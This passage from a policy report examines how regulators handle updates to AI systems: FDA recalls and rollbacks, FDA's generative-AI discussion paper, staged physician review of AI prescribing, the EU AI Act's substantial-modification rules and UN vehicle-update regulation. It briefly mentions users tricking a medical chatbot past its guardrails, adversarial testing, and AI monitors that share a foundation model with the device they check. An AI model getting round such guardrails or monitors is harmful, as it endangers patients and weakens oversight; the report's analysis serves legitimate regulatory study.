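Lee and colleagues also report that the odds of recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation. In Ren and colleagues' raw figures, 7.8 per cent of devices with no clinical performance study were recalled, compared with 2.6 per cent of those with one. The evidence was weaker after they accounted for other differences. Devices whose public documents did not make clear whether there had been a study had an estimated recall rate 1.39 times as high as devices with a study, but the plausible range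 was 0.84 to 3.52, which includes no difference.

Hardware made a much clearer difference. Companies had recalled 12.1 per cent of devices that combined software with equipment, against 2.1 per cent of standalone software. The FDA's list includes entire scanners that have an AI feature, which can fail in many ways unrelated to AI. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for whether a device included hardware, which could explain part of their result on validation if scanners are recalled more often and also tend to reach the market without clinical studies.

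The reasons for individual recalls support this reading. The examples in Lin and colleagues include lubricating grease that left marks on head scans, a probe handle that could crack, and software that flipped images left to right or brought up the wrong patient. A flipped image can cause a serious diagnostic error even when the AI model has no fault. Only one of the examples given for the 40 recalled devices, low sensitivity that delayed diagnosis, looks like a failure that model drift would produce.

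Chen and colleagues attribute 46 per cent of recalls to software, mostly to its design, but do not separate the AI model from the code around it. Companies were still investigating the cause of another 23 per cent. Only 7 of the 162 recalls were explicitly linked to software changes. This is mildly reassuring about updates, although some of the design faults may have been introduced in a new version.

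Recall figures do not show that AI models rarely go wrong. A recall can happen only after someone notices a fault, and Lee and colleagues could not count corrections that companies released as ordinary updates. Even injuries that are much easier to see than a missed tumour can go unreported. In 2023, an FDA inspector discovered that a warming blanket for hypothermia patients had burned people's skin and that its manufacturer had not reported the burns, although the law required it to. The recall began in December 2024.

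### Patients already assessed

The longer a fault goes unnoticed, the more decisions it affects, and correcting the software does not correct those decisions. In the earlier monitoring example, the device missed about 15 additional cases before a typical alarm. If that device is the lung classifier, a recall restores the old sensitivity for future patients, but the scans of those 15 people remain unflagged.

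To find the missed cancers, the hospital has to go back through the scans. Suppose it scanned 1,500 people over those three months, and the classifier missed 30 of the 150 who had cancer. If the classifier also flags 10 per cent of people without cancer, it left 1,245 scans unflagged. Running the corrected version on all of these would probably find about half of the 30 missed cancers, and would take far less work than having radiologists read every scan again. The hospital can do this only if it kept the images and knows which version assessed each patient.

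FDA says a recall can include notifying patients and monitoring their health, so a company can include this kind of search in its plan. In the Caption Health case, FDA's record lists no request to measure earlier patients again. Their old results could also mislead doctors later. If the software had put a patient's ejection fraction at 55 per cent when it was really 45, a correct reading of 45 a year later would look like a sudden decline.

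### Finding a version to return to

A rollback, or return to an earlier version, works best when a recent update caused the fault and the version before it was sound. The company can then remove the fault before it understands exactly what went wrong. It needs a working copy of the old version and evidence that it performs well on current patients.

Rolling back to an earlier version may not fix the fault, and may not be possible. A design fault may have been present since the first release, so that every earlier version has it too. A rollback also does little against drift, because the older model is used with the same new scanners and patients, and may perform worse on them than the model it replaces. An old version can bring back errors that later updates had fixed. If a classifier depends on another company's foundation model, the classifier's maker may be unable to restore the combination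 it originally tested.

Device law gives only limited help in choosing which earlier version to restore. The last version that FDA reviewed may be several releases old, as CARA's version numbers suggest. A company with a change plan may have several later versions that passed their tests, and its own records are the best guide to choosing among them. It would be sensible for the company to make this choice before each release, and to run the previous version on recent cases from time to time so that it knows how that version performs if it needs it.

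### When switching off does harm

If no version is good enough, the remaining options are to restrict the software or turn it off. Whether that helps patients depends on how well the hospital manages without it. Suppose radiologists find 75 of every 100 lung cancers when they work alone, 90 with the classifier working properly, and 82 when it is faulty. Turning off the faulty classifier would raise the number of missed cancers from 18 to 25 per 100, so patients would be better off if the hospital kept using it, with a warning, until a patch arrived. If radiologists trusted the faulty classifier so much that they found only 70 with it, the hospital should turn it off at once.

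A hospital that has used the software for years may not know how well its radiologists would perform without it, and they may have lost some of their skill. The hospital may also have too few radiologists to take over the work. Software that reports normal X-rays without a radiologist saves staff time, and if it stopped suddenly, patients would wait longer for their results.

FDA recognises the problem in general terms. Its list of factors for a recall strategy includes the "continued availability of essential products", and companies that recall an implant often ask doctors to discuss with patients whether removing it is riskier than leaving it in. Trade associations told GAO that leaving a recall open after the device is fixed can also harm patients, who may turn to a less helpful treatment. The associations have an interest in closing recalls quickly, but their concern is reasonable, because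 a doctor who sees an open recall cannot easily tell whether the device is still faulty.

A hospital can reduce the harm of withdrawing software by keeping a manual procedure ready and enough staff who practise it. This costs money every year, which cancels some of the software's savings. Without a manual procedure, the hospital might have to keep using software it knows to be faulty. Armed forces would face the same problem if they had to withdraw a system during an operation.

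## When the changes cannot be listed in advance

A change plan suits a company that knows roughly what the next few versions of its product will look like. The maker of the lung-scan classifier can plan to retrain it on more scans and support a second scanner, and can set a test for each change. The maker of a medical chatbot usually can't be so specific, because it changes the chatbot often and in ways that are hard to foresee.

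Suppose a company sells a program that discusses symptoms with patients and advises them whether to see a doctor. The company built it on another firm's foundation model and added a prompt that gives the model standing instructions in ordinary language, a retrieval system that looks up medical guidelines, and guardrails that block certain answers.

### Why generative AI strains a change plan

Patients can type anything into such a program. Twenty symptoms, each present or absent, make more than a million combinations, before counting the different ways to describe them. FDA normally expects a company to test a representative sample of inputs and outputs. For generative AI, it accepts that the range may be too large for this to be practical (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

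The program's answers to the same question also vary. If it gives dangerous advice 2 per cent of the time when patients ask a particular question, a single test will miss the problem 98 per cent of the time, and 50 tests will still miss it about 36 per cent of the time. This makes it harder to measure how good one version is, and so harder to tell whether the next one is worse.

The company might also edit its prompt every week, perhaps because a user has found a way to make the program discuss something it shouldn't. Any edit could affect any answer. A plan that listed "changes to the prompt" would permit almost anything, and one that listed the exact wording of each change would soon be out of date. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law firm's summary, FDA thinks change plans may help with some changes to generative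 AI but recognises that many changes are hard to specify fully.

Finally, the supplier of the foundation model may revise it. The supplier then decides when the change happens, whereas under an ordinary change plan the device's maker decides when to release an update. One revision can affect every device built on the model at once.

Few regulated products face these problems yet. FDA told MedTech Dive that it had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none enabled by generative AI. The consultancy Innolitics counts one, a program from UpDoc that FDA cleared in December 2025. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the program as a conversational layer around a fixed medical protocol, which may be why FDA doesn't count it. This design avoids much of the difficulty because UpDoc can change the conversational layer without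 changing the protocol. The program can still go wrong if the language model misinterprets a patient's words and passes the wrong information to the protocol.

### FDA's discussion paper

FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* on 18 August 2026. It is a request for comment with 26 questions and sets no policy. It also leaves open whether FDA has the legal authority to do what the document discusses.

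Formal policy on generative AI devices could be months or years away, according to *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) by the law firm Covington. Covington points out that FDA authorised its first change plans as early as 2020, before Congress had given it explicit authority and before it had guidance on them. The rules for generative AI may similarly emerge from decisions about individual products.

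The FDA suggests rating each function of a device by how independently it acts and by how much harm an error could do. The least independent functions only give information, such as a patient's risk of heart disease. More independent functions direct someone to act, for instance by urging a patient to go to an emergency department. Still more independent functions act under a clinician's supervision, and the most independent act entirely on their own.

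Equally independent functions can differ greatly in the harm they could cause. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) gives FDA's example of software that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat, which is less risky than software that orders clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke. FDA's 2019 paper used the seriousness of the patient's condition instead. The potential harm from an error seems a better guide, since software can make a minor mistake about a serious disease.

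A chatbot is hard to place on the first scale because a conversation can begin with general information and end with an instruction. The FDA is considering whether to judge such devices on whole, realistic conversations. It also suggests that adding "talk to your doctor" would not make an instruction less directive. Programs for patients might rate as riskier than programs for doctors, because patients are less able to spot a wrong answer.

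Covington notes that FDA does not explain how much evidence it would want for each combination of independence and harm, or how the ratings relate to its three existing device classes. Companies therefore can't yet tell from the scheme what they would have to do.

### Testing a device like a doctor

FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach for generative AI, similar to how doctors are trained. Doctors cannot be tested on every patient they might meet, so their training relies on exams, supervised practice and later checks. Under FDA's approach, a company would first test its device on benchmarks, which are reusable tests with fixed scoring rules, and then confirm that it works in realistic clinical conditions.

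Innolitics lists ten things that the benchmarks might cover. For the symptom program, testers could check whether it recognises a heart attack as the patient gives more details, and whether its answers express uncertainty when the evidence is disputed. They could phrase the same complaint in several ways, or try to trick the program into discussing forbidden subjects. A program that sent everyone to hospital would score badly, because FDA is concerned about unnecessary care as well as missed emergencies.

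FDA would want these tests to cover the finished device. The law firm WSGR explains that a foundation model's score on a medical exam is weak evidence about a product built on it, because the prompt, guardrails and user interface also affect how the product behaves. Public benchmarks are also less reliable because their questions and answers may have been in a model's training data. FDA asks whether independent organisations could keep test sets secret from developers, which would help prevent this.

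For clinical confirmation, FDA describes five methods:

- running the device on records of past patients
- "shadow deployment", in which the device runs alongside normal care but clinicians don't see its answers
- conversations with actors who play patients
- having clinicians judge how the device handled real cases
- a prospective study, which follows new patients and could be a randomised trial

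FDA says that not every device would need a prospective study.

It is less clear what a good result would be. FDA mentions comparing the device with a panel of clinicians, with a typical clinician, or with the care patients would get without it. Suppose a typical doctor correctly sends 90 per cent of urgent cases to hospital, the program sends 85 per cent, and patients deciding alone go in 70 per cent of such cases. The program does worse than the doctor but much better than patients on their own, so whether it passes depends on which comparison FDA chooses. Digital Health Insights, a trade publication, adds that matching an average clinician would not settle who is liable for harm or whether patients would trust the device.

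Lenz thinks that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially new names for the verification and validation that device makers already do. Her more serious objection is that FDA doesn't discuss how a company should derive its acceptance criteria when a device's answers vary. The comparison with doctors also has limits. A doctor who can manage a difficult heart case can usually manage a simple one, so examiners can test a few skills and infer the rest. That inference is riskier for a language model, which may get a hard question right and an easier one wrong.

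### Testing again after each change

The results of the first assessment could also serve as a baseline. After changing the prompt or the model, the company would repeat the tests and compare the scores. FDA could then approve the tests that every new version must pass, without needing a complete list of the changes.

This is probably the paper's most useful idea, but it makes the tests more important. When a company lists a change in advance, reviewers can consider what it might break and ask for a suitable test. If the company can change anything, any fault the standard tests don't cover will get through. A company that edited its prompt weekly would also run the tests 52 times a year, so errors from repeated testing would build up quickly.

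FDA has not decided which changes would need its permission. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes options ranging from a note in the company's quality records to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect.

Between changes, the company could repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and watch for drift. Independent clinicians could review samples of real conversations. Because reviewing conversations is slow, FDA also asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents", meaning other AI systems, could do some of the monitoring, and how to evaluate them. A supervisor built on the same foundation model as the device might make the same mistakes, so their agreement would be weak evidence that an answer was right. Innolitics recommends comparing an AI judge's judgements with people's on a sample of cases.

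### When the supplier changes the model

A device maker can't test an updated foundation model before patients use it unless the maker knows the update is coming. FDA asks what contracts and technical controls could help. A contract might require the supplier to announce updates in advance and keep the old version available while the device maker tests the new one. The device maker would also want the right to stay on a fixed version, although this only postpones the problem if the supplier eventually retires that version.

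Innolitics has suggested running a fixed set of tests every night to catch unannounced changes. This would quickly reveal a large change in the program's answers, but would be much less likely to show that the program had become slightly worse at recognising a rare emergency, since the set might contain few such cases.

FDA also wants to know more about the models themselves. It already lets companies file confidential information about components in a device master file, and it is considering a voluntary version for foundation models. The supplier could describe the model's design, training data, known failures and safety measures, and promise to give notice of updates. With the supplier's permission, a device maker could refer to the file in its application without seeing it. Accepting the file would not mean that FDA had approved the model, and the device maker would still have to show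 that its product was safe and effective.

A master file would save FDA from reviewing the same model from scratch for every device. It would help the device maker less, because the maker needs to know when the model changes and may not be allowed to read the file. Suppliers may also choose not to take part. FDA acknowledges that they have "limited incentive to disclose", since medical devices may be a small part of their business. Innolitics argues that a file could help a supplier win device makers as customers, which is plausible if several suppliers offer models of similar quality.

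### Less evidence before approval, more monitoring afterwards

The paper's most important question is whether FDA should accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks when it authorises the device, and rely more on monitoring afterwards.

Innolitics argues for this exchange. A study before approval measures one version on one group of patients, months before the product goes on sale, and the company must pay for it before earning any revenue. Monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics helps companies obtain FDA authorisation, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its argument has force. If the symptom program's prompt changes 30 times in its first year, a large study of the original version provides fairly little information about the program patients are using at the end of that year.

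The main risk is to patients. If the company tests its program on 300 cases and finds no dangerous advice, the true rate of such advice could still plausibly be as high as 1 per cent. If FDA accepts 100 cases instead, the rate could be as high as 3 per cent. With 10,000 users a month, that raises the number of patients who might get dangerous advice from 100 a month to 300. People who join a clinical trial agree to such risks, but patients who use an authorised product may assume that someone has already ruled them out.

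Supporters can reply that patients also suffer while they wait for a useful device. This is a good reply when patients can't see a doctor, and a weaker one when they would otherwise get good care. That suggests FDA should accept more uncertainty for some uses than for others, and that companies should tell patients how limited the evidence is.

Companies might also fail to monitor their products properly after they go on sale. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working well, but that in her experience "that's not always happening". Companies have a financial reason not to look closely for faults, because finding one could reduce sales. Innolitics says any serious manufacturer will monitor its product anyway, but others may not. It would be better for FDA to set the monitoring schedule and require independent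 clinicians to do the reviews.

FDA may not have the power to require such monitoring for every device, and Lenz thinks the paper's ideas about monitoring may need new legal authority. The De Novo route could partly solve this for new types of device. A speaker at FDA's advisory committee meeting in November 2024 said a generative AI device might need to take that route, according to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. FDA could then attach "special controls", which are requirements for that type of device and can by law include post-market surveillance.

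Even with good monitoring, FDA would need to be able to act on bad results, and its record on recalls shows that it can rarely force a product off the market quickly. One solution would be an authorisation that expired unless the company produced good results by a certain date. That would be a large change to device law and might well need an act of Congress.

FDA guidance already allows data collected after approval to settle some remaining questions about whether a device works. In practice, Lenz writes, FDA has been reluctant to approve devices while those questions are open. That reluctance makes sense if FDA doubts it could withdraw a device that performed badly.

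FDA is trying a version of the exchange on a small scale in its TEMPO pilot, which exempts certain companies from premarket authorisation requirements while they collect data from real use. MedTech Dive reports that one participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone through an AI voice agent. The pilot could provide evidence about whether companies monitor their products well when FDA lets them skip the usual review.

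### Responses to the paper

The FDA received more than 500 comments, and their advice differed widely, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Vaidya found that doctors' and hospitals' groups repeated their view that developers should be responsible. The American Medical Association (AMA) called for oversight in proportion to risk.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which represents businesses including device makers and foundation model providers, supports rating devices by their independence and potential harm, but wants objective criteria and worked examples because two companies could otherwise rate the same product differently. It also warns that sharp boundaries between risk levels would encourage companies to design products that fall just below them. It prefers to test whether a device performs specific tasks well, and thinks the term "competency" wrongly implies a general ability like a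 person's. This is a fair criticism of the name, though many of the benchmarks FDA describes do test specific tasks.

Some of these disagreements predate the paper. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that after the 2024 committee meeting, the device makers' group AdvaMed argued that FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted FDA to update its routes to market. Committee members suggested reviewing chat transcripts and creating a central database of errors.

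If FDA asks too much of medical chatbots, patients may end up relying on products that nobody has tested for medical use, because general-purpose chatbots that make no medical claims are mostly outside FDA's control. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that many companies are staying with uses that FDA doesn't regulate until it clarifies what it wants. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a non-profit for young adults with chronic conditions, would prefer to extend oversight to chatbots whether or not companies market them for health.

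FDA has since given little sign of which approach it favours. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the paper would inform future guidance. US and UK regulators discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI at a conference in Boston, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

### Staged trust

Giving a system more independence in stages can also limit the risk to patients. Suppose a state lets an AI system issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

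Acne is a sensible place to start. The system acts largely on its own, but its mistakes are unlikely to do serious harm, so it resembles FDA's strep throat example more than the stroke one. The first stage also protects patients directly, because the physician can stop a bad prescription before anyone uses it, while later reviews can only find mistakes that have already reached patients.

These reviews are less likely to catch a mistake when mistakes are rare. If a fraction p of prescriptions are wrong and a physician checks n prescriptions at random, the chance of seeing at least one mistake is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table assumes a weekly sample of 20 prescriptions and a physician who recognises every mistake.

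| Share of prescriptions that are wrong | Chance of seeing one in the first 100 | Chance of seeing one in the first 500 | Chance of seeing one in a weekly sample of 20 | Chance of seeing one in a year of weekly samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% | 18% | More than 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% | 2% | 65% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% | 0.2% | 10% |

The first 500 reviews would almost certainly reveal a common mistake but would probably miss one that affected 1 patient in 1,000. Finding no mistakes in 500 reviews would be consistent with a true error rate as high as 0.6 per cent. If the system then wrote 1,000 prescriptions a week, a random weekly sample of 20 would cover 2 per cent of them, so on average the system would make 50 mistakes for each one that appeared in the sample.

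The physician could do better by checking more of the patients who are most at risk. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 patients each week are pregnant and that the system gives each of them an unsuitable drug 10 per cent of the time. That is one mistake a week on average, and checking a random sample of 20 patients has about a 2 per cent chance of finding one. Checking all ten pregnant patients would take half the work and have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one. But this works only if someone has thought of the risk beforehand, so the physician should still check some prescriptions at random.

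Staged trust also assumes that the system stays the same. The first 500 reviews are evidence about the version those patients used, and a new foundation model could make different mistakes. The safest response to a major change would be for the physician to approve each prescription again, but a company that changed its model every month might then never get beyond the first stage.

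## Rules for changing systems in other civilian fields

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies the idea of planning changes in advance to fields outside medicine. Its strictest rules are for "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it belongs to a product that already needs an outside safety check, such as many medical devices, or because of what people use it for, such as ranking job applicants or deciding who qualifies for public benefits. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes.

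Before a high-risk system goes on sale or into use, its provider, usually the company that developed it, must check that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. This check is called a conformity assessment. The Act calls the organisation that uses the system the deployer.

### When a change needs a new assessment

The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change made after the system enters the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the requirements or alter its intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the Act's preamble, gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance.

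A provider can therefore avoid a new assessment by planning changes in advance. The European Commission's *Article 43* states in paragraph 4 that changes to a system that keeps learning after release are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation. A company that retrains a locked model once a year has to rely on the general definition instead, but the result should be the same.

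It is often unclear whether an unplanned change affects compliance, and CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that the Commission was still preparing guidance on this in June 2026. CERRE, a Brussels think tank, suggests looking for new functions that add risk and for significant effects on performance, bias or robustness. It wants routine updates to stay outside the rule. That would benefit companies like Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which supported or contributed to the series. But CERRE also suggests checking periodically whether many small updates have added up to a substantial modification, which would help against bio-creep.

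### Who checks the plan

Under the AI Act, the amount of outside review depends on the field. For most medical AI, a notified body, an independent organisation that authorities designate to assess products, takes part in the assessment. For recruitment, education, public benefits and most other sensitive uses, providers assess their own systems under Article 43(2). The provider then writes the list of planned changes, decides whether the list is good enough, and later decides whether each update fits it. In the US, device makers also decide whether each update fits their change plan, but FDA decides whether the plan is good enough before it authorises the device. The Commission can extend outside assessment to more uses.

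The Act also requires less detail than FDA does. Its documentation annex requires a detailed description of the planned changes and of the technical means of keeping the system compliant. Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, note that the Act does not specify how detailed the description must be. Until there are standards, they would treat retraining as substantial if it alters clinically relevant performance recorded in the documentation. This reading is cautious, and a provider that assesses itself may prefer a looser one.

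CERRE observes that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment. A broad description leaves room for more updates later. FDA limits that room by refusing plans that alter the intended use. Read literally, the Act's definition exempts even a change of purpose if the provider planned it, although the first assessment would presumably have had to cover the new purpose.

The Act goes further than US rules on suppliers of foundation models and other components, because it already requires the supplier and the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs. Khan and Saeed warn that a provider may still have little power to make a supplier hand over documents, particularly if the supplier is outside the EU. They recommend making the documents a condition of purchase.

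Even a well-planned update can cause problems in another system. CERRE describes a hospital where one program scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The first program's provider recalibrates it under a change plan, and its accuracy for elderly patients improves. But if some patients now get a lower score, the ward alarm will alert staff to them later. Nobody has changed the alarm, so its provider has no modification to assess, and the first program may have passed all its provider's tests.

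### The proposed change plans for EU medical devices

European device law has no equivalent of the FDA plan yet, but the Commission proposed adding one in December 2025. A manufacturer would submit the plan with its application and could then make the listed changes without a new authorisation. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* explains that an update can currently trigger a new assessment under device law, the AI Act or both, and that the cost often leads companies to sell static models.

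The paper welcomes the plans but criticises them for covering only changes that a company can anticipate when it applies. The plans would not suit a diagnostic model that keeps learning from new data, or an AI agent that uses a database whose contents change. One of the authors works for the device maker Philips, which would gain from more flexible rules. The criticism is correct, but it applies to any plan that lists changes.

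Parliament and the member states' governments may still revise the proposal and will probably adopt it in 2027 or 2028. Meanwhile, medical AI remains subject to both device law and the AI Act. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where device law already gives enough protection for parts of the AI Act to be set aside.

### Monitoring, incidents and correction

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their high-risk systems perform throughout their lifetime. This duty is more active than the one most makers of AI devices have in the United States. The Act sets no general limit on how far performance may fall. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

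Under Article 73, the provider must report serious incidents to the national authority that supervises the market. These include deaths, serious harm to health, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The usual limit is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, or 10 days if someone has died. Because breaches of fundamental rights count, the duty is also relevant to systems that cannot injure anyone directly, such as software that ranks job applicants.

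Article 20 requires a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and tell the deployers. If the system also endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the cause and inform the authority. The authority can also order a correction, withdrawal or recall. As written, this power is broader than FDA's, which covers only the most serious hazards.

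### When the rules apply

These duties have not yet been tested, because lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The reasons included delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national authorities. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and set these dates:

- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, including those for recruitment and public benefits. The original date was 2 August 2026.
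- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need an outside safety check, including medical devices.
- 2 August 2030 for older systems intended for public authorities.

The postponement formally covers the definition of high risk and the duties of providers, including Article 20. The articles on reassessment, monitoring and incidents depend on that definition, so they have little effect until it applies.

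A provider that lawfully sold even one copy of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Until then, a provider can avoid the cost of compliance by leaving an old system unchanged, even if an update would make it fairer or more accurate.

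### Ranking applicants for rent support

According to *Essential Services Spotlight*, the law firm McCann FitzGerald's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, software that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits is high-risk. Suppose a city can afford 200 emergency rent grants and 1,000 households apply. Without help, 200 of them would lose their homes within six months. A vendor's software estimates each household's risk, and the city pays the 200 households with the highest scores.

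The vendor tests each version on records from before the scheme began, which show who lost their home without help. Of the 200 households at risk, 120 have a lease and 80 are lodgers. The vendor is considering two updates. Update A uses more recent income data for everyone, and update B adds landlords' payment records, which exist only for tenants with a lease.

| Version | At-risk tenants with a lease who get a grant (of 120) | At-risk lodgers who get a grant (of 80) | Total (of 200) |
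|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 84 (70%) | 56 (70%) | 140 |
| Update A | 90 (75%) | 60 (75%) | 150 |
| Update B | 102 (85%) | 48 (60%) | 150 |

Both updates improve prediction by the same amount overall, each reaching ten more households in need. Update A helps both tenants with a lease and lodgers, while Update B changes who bears the errors, because it misses 18 fewer tenants with a lease but eight more lodgers.

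The Act might treat the two updates identically. If the vendor's first assessment planned for new financial data, provided the software still reached at least 140 of the 200 households, both updates would be planned changes and neither would need a new assessment. The vendor could also choose to require that neither group's rate fall by more than 5 points, in which case only update A would qualify as a planned change.

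If the vendor had planned neither update, the question would be whether they affect compliance. The Act requires providers to look for bias in their data that could harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, such as ethnic discrimination in social protection. Update B would probably be a substantial modification if most of the lodgers belonged to an ethnic minority. The case would be weaker if most were students, although the same number of people would lose their homes. CERRE says retraining that changes accuracy for different groups might affect compliance, but its recruitment example leaves open whether such a shift would be large enough.

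The city could also change the ranking without changing the predictions. Suppose it uses the software's settings to move families with children up the list. Of the 200 households at risk, 90 have children. The current version reaches 63 of those 90 and 77 of the other 110. The new setting reaches 81 households with children and 49 without. The total falls from 140 to 130, which would be a worse result on the vendor's test, but a city council that wanted to protect children might consider it an improvement.

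Whether this is a substantial modification could depend on how the vendor's documents state the system's purpose. If the stated purpose is "ranking applicants for rent support", it has not changed, but if it is "ranking applicants by their risk of losing their home", it arguably has. The city might then become the provider of the modified system and have to assess it. The original vendor would have to help by supplying documentation, disclosing known weaknesses and giving technical access. None of this would settle whether children should come first. An elected council has a better claim to decide that than a software vendor, but the Act's test for a substantial modification does not depend on who made the choice.

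Monitoring might miss the harm from update B. A lodger who has to leave a room may never appear in court records, so the city could easily undercount the group that the update made worse off. The grants also make the software's mistakes harder to detect, because a household that receives one and keeps its home might have kept it without it. Hospitals have the same problem when staff act on a warning and prevent the event it predicted.

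To check for ethnic bias, the vendor or the city might need data on applicants' ethnicity, which privacy law normally restricts. The Digital Omnibus lets both use such data if this is strictly necessary and other data would not be enough. They must delete it once they have corrected the bias or its retention period ends, whichever comes first. This protects applicants, but it may prevent the vendor from testing the next update on the same people. A public equality body can also obtain the system's documentation through the market authority if it needs this for its work.

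If the city discovered the problem, it could return to the earlier version and review the applications of the lodgers it had refused. This is easier in one respect than correcting a medical error, because a city can pay a grant late, though a late payment does not restore a home that a family has already lost.

### Certifying how a carmaker updates its software

United Nations Regulation No. 156, adopted in 2020, addresses frequent updates by requiring vehicle regulators to examine the carmaker's process for updating software as well as the vehicle itself. The EU has applied it to all new vehicles since July 2024, but the United States does not use it.

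The carmaker first needs a certificate, valid for at most three years, for its update management system. To get one, it must show an approval authority that it can record which software each vehicle type runs, identify the vehicles each update is for and check that the update is compatible with them. It must also have a procedure for deciding whether an update affects safety or any feature that an authority has approved, such as the brakes. If an update does affect an approved feature, the carmaker must return to the authority, which may require new tests and extend the approval. The carmaker can release other updates without asking the authority.

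Under the regulation, vehicle owners must also receive information about over-the-air updates. If installation fails, the vehicle must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state, which is more than FDA requires of a change plan.

This resembles FDA's abandoned Pre-Cert programme, which also assessed companies, but it keeps a separate check on the product. It also suits changes that nobody can list in advance, because the authority approves the method of sorting updates instead of the updates themselves. Its weakness is that the carmaker sorts the updates. If the carmaker wrongly decides that an update does not affect the brakes, the authority may not hear about it until something goes wrong.

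Much of this could work for the rent software. An outside body could certify the vendor's update process every three years, a check the AI Act leaves out. The vendor could keep a register showing which version ranked each applicant, so that the city could find everyone affected by a faulty update. The vendor could also be required to report any update that changed results for a listed group, even if overall accuracy improved. This rule would require outside review for update B but might not require it for update A.

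The technical standard is harder to transfer. UN rules require an ordinary car to stop from 100 kilometres per hour within 70 metres in the standard test, so an authority can measure whether new braking software is good enough. No comparable figure exists for the share of lodgers a rent scheme should reach. A carmaker can also shorten one car's stopping distance without lengthening another's, but when a scheme has only 200 grants, every household that an update moves into the top 200 pushes another one out. The household that loses its place has usually had no say in the update and may never learn of it.

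## Whether a change in values can be specified and tested

In the rent example, the city could move families with children up the list without changing any predictions, and no test of the predictions could show whether that was right. A change plan can cover this kind of change only if someone can describe it precisely in advance and then test it. Medical devices are a useful place to start because they already contain value choices that regulators approve.

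### Thresholds as value choices

The lung-scan classifier gives each patient a probability of cancer, and its maker chooses the threshold above which the software flags the scan. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have cancer. With a low threshold, the classifier misses 5 cancers and raises 180 false alarms. With a higher one, it misses 15 and raises 45. The low threshold finds 10 more cancers but raises 135 more false alarms, or 13.5 for each extra cancer found. A doctor who thinks a missed cancer is 20 times as bad as a false alarm should prefer the low threshold, and one who thinks it is 10 times as bad should prefer the higher one, even if they agree on how likely each patient is to have cancer.

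More generally, let p be the probability that a patient has cancer, and suppose a missed cancer is r times as bad as a false alarm. The software should flag the patient when the expected harm of not flagging, p × r, is greater than the expected harm of a false alarm, 1 − p. That happens when p is above 1/(1 + r). If r is 19, the right threshold is 5 per cent, and if r is 4, it is 20 per cent. We can also calculate r from the threshold. A company that sets the threshold at 10 per cent is treating a missed cancer as nine times as bad as a false alarm, even if nobody there has considered that ratio.

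Overall accuracy does not show this choice because it counts both errors equally. Suppose that among the same 1,000 patients, version A misses 10 cancers and raises 90 false alarms, while version B misses 30 and raises 70. Both are right about 900 patients. With version B, 20 fewer healthy people have an unnecessary biopsy or follow-up scan, but 20 more people with cancer go home without a warning. FDA's separate limits for sensitivity and specificity would detect the difference, but someone still has to choose them.

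Language models also weigh one kind of error against another, often without anyone having set the weights. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026), a study of emergency triage, inferred from models' recommendations how much weight they gave each kind of error. Much of one deployed tool's unsafe behaviour could be explained by the lack of an instruction on how to weigh under-triage (treating an emergency as less urgent than it is) against over-triage. Plain-language instructions moved capable models towards the priorities the researchers stated. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to set a system's values deliberately, but it also means a one-sentence edit to a prompt can change them.

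### Why triage is harder

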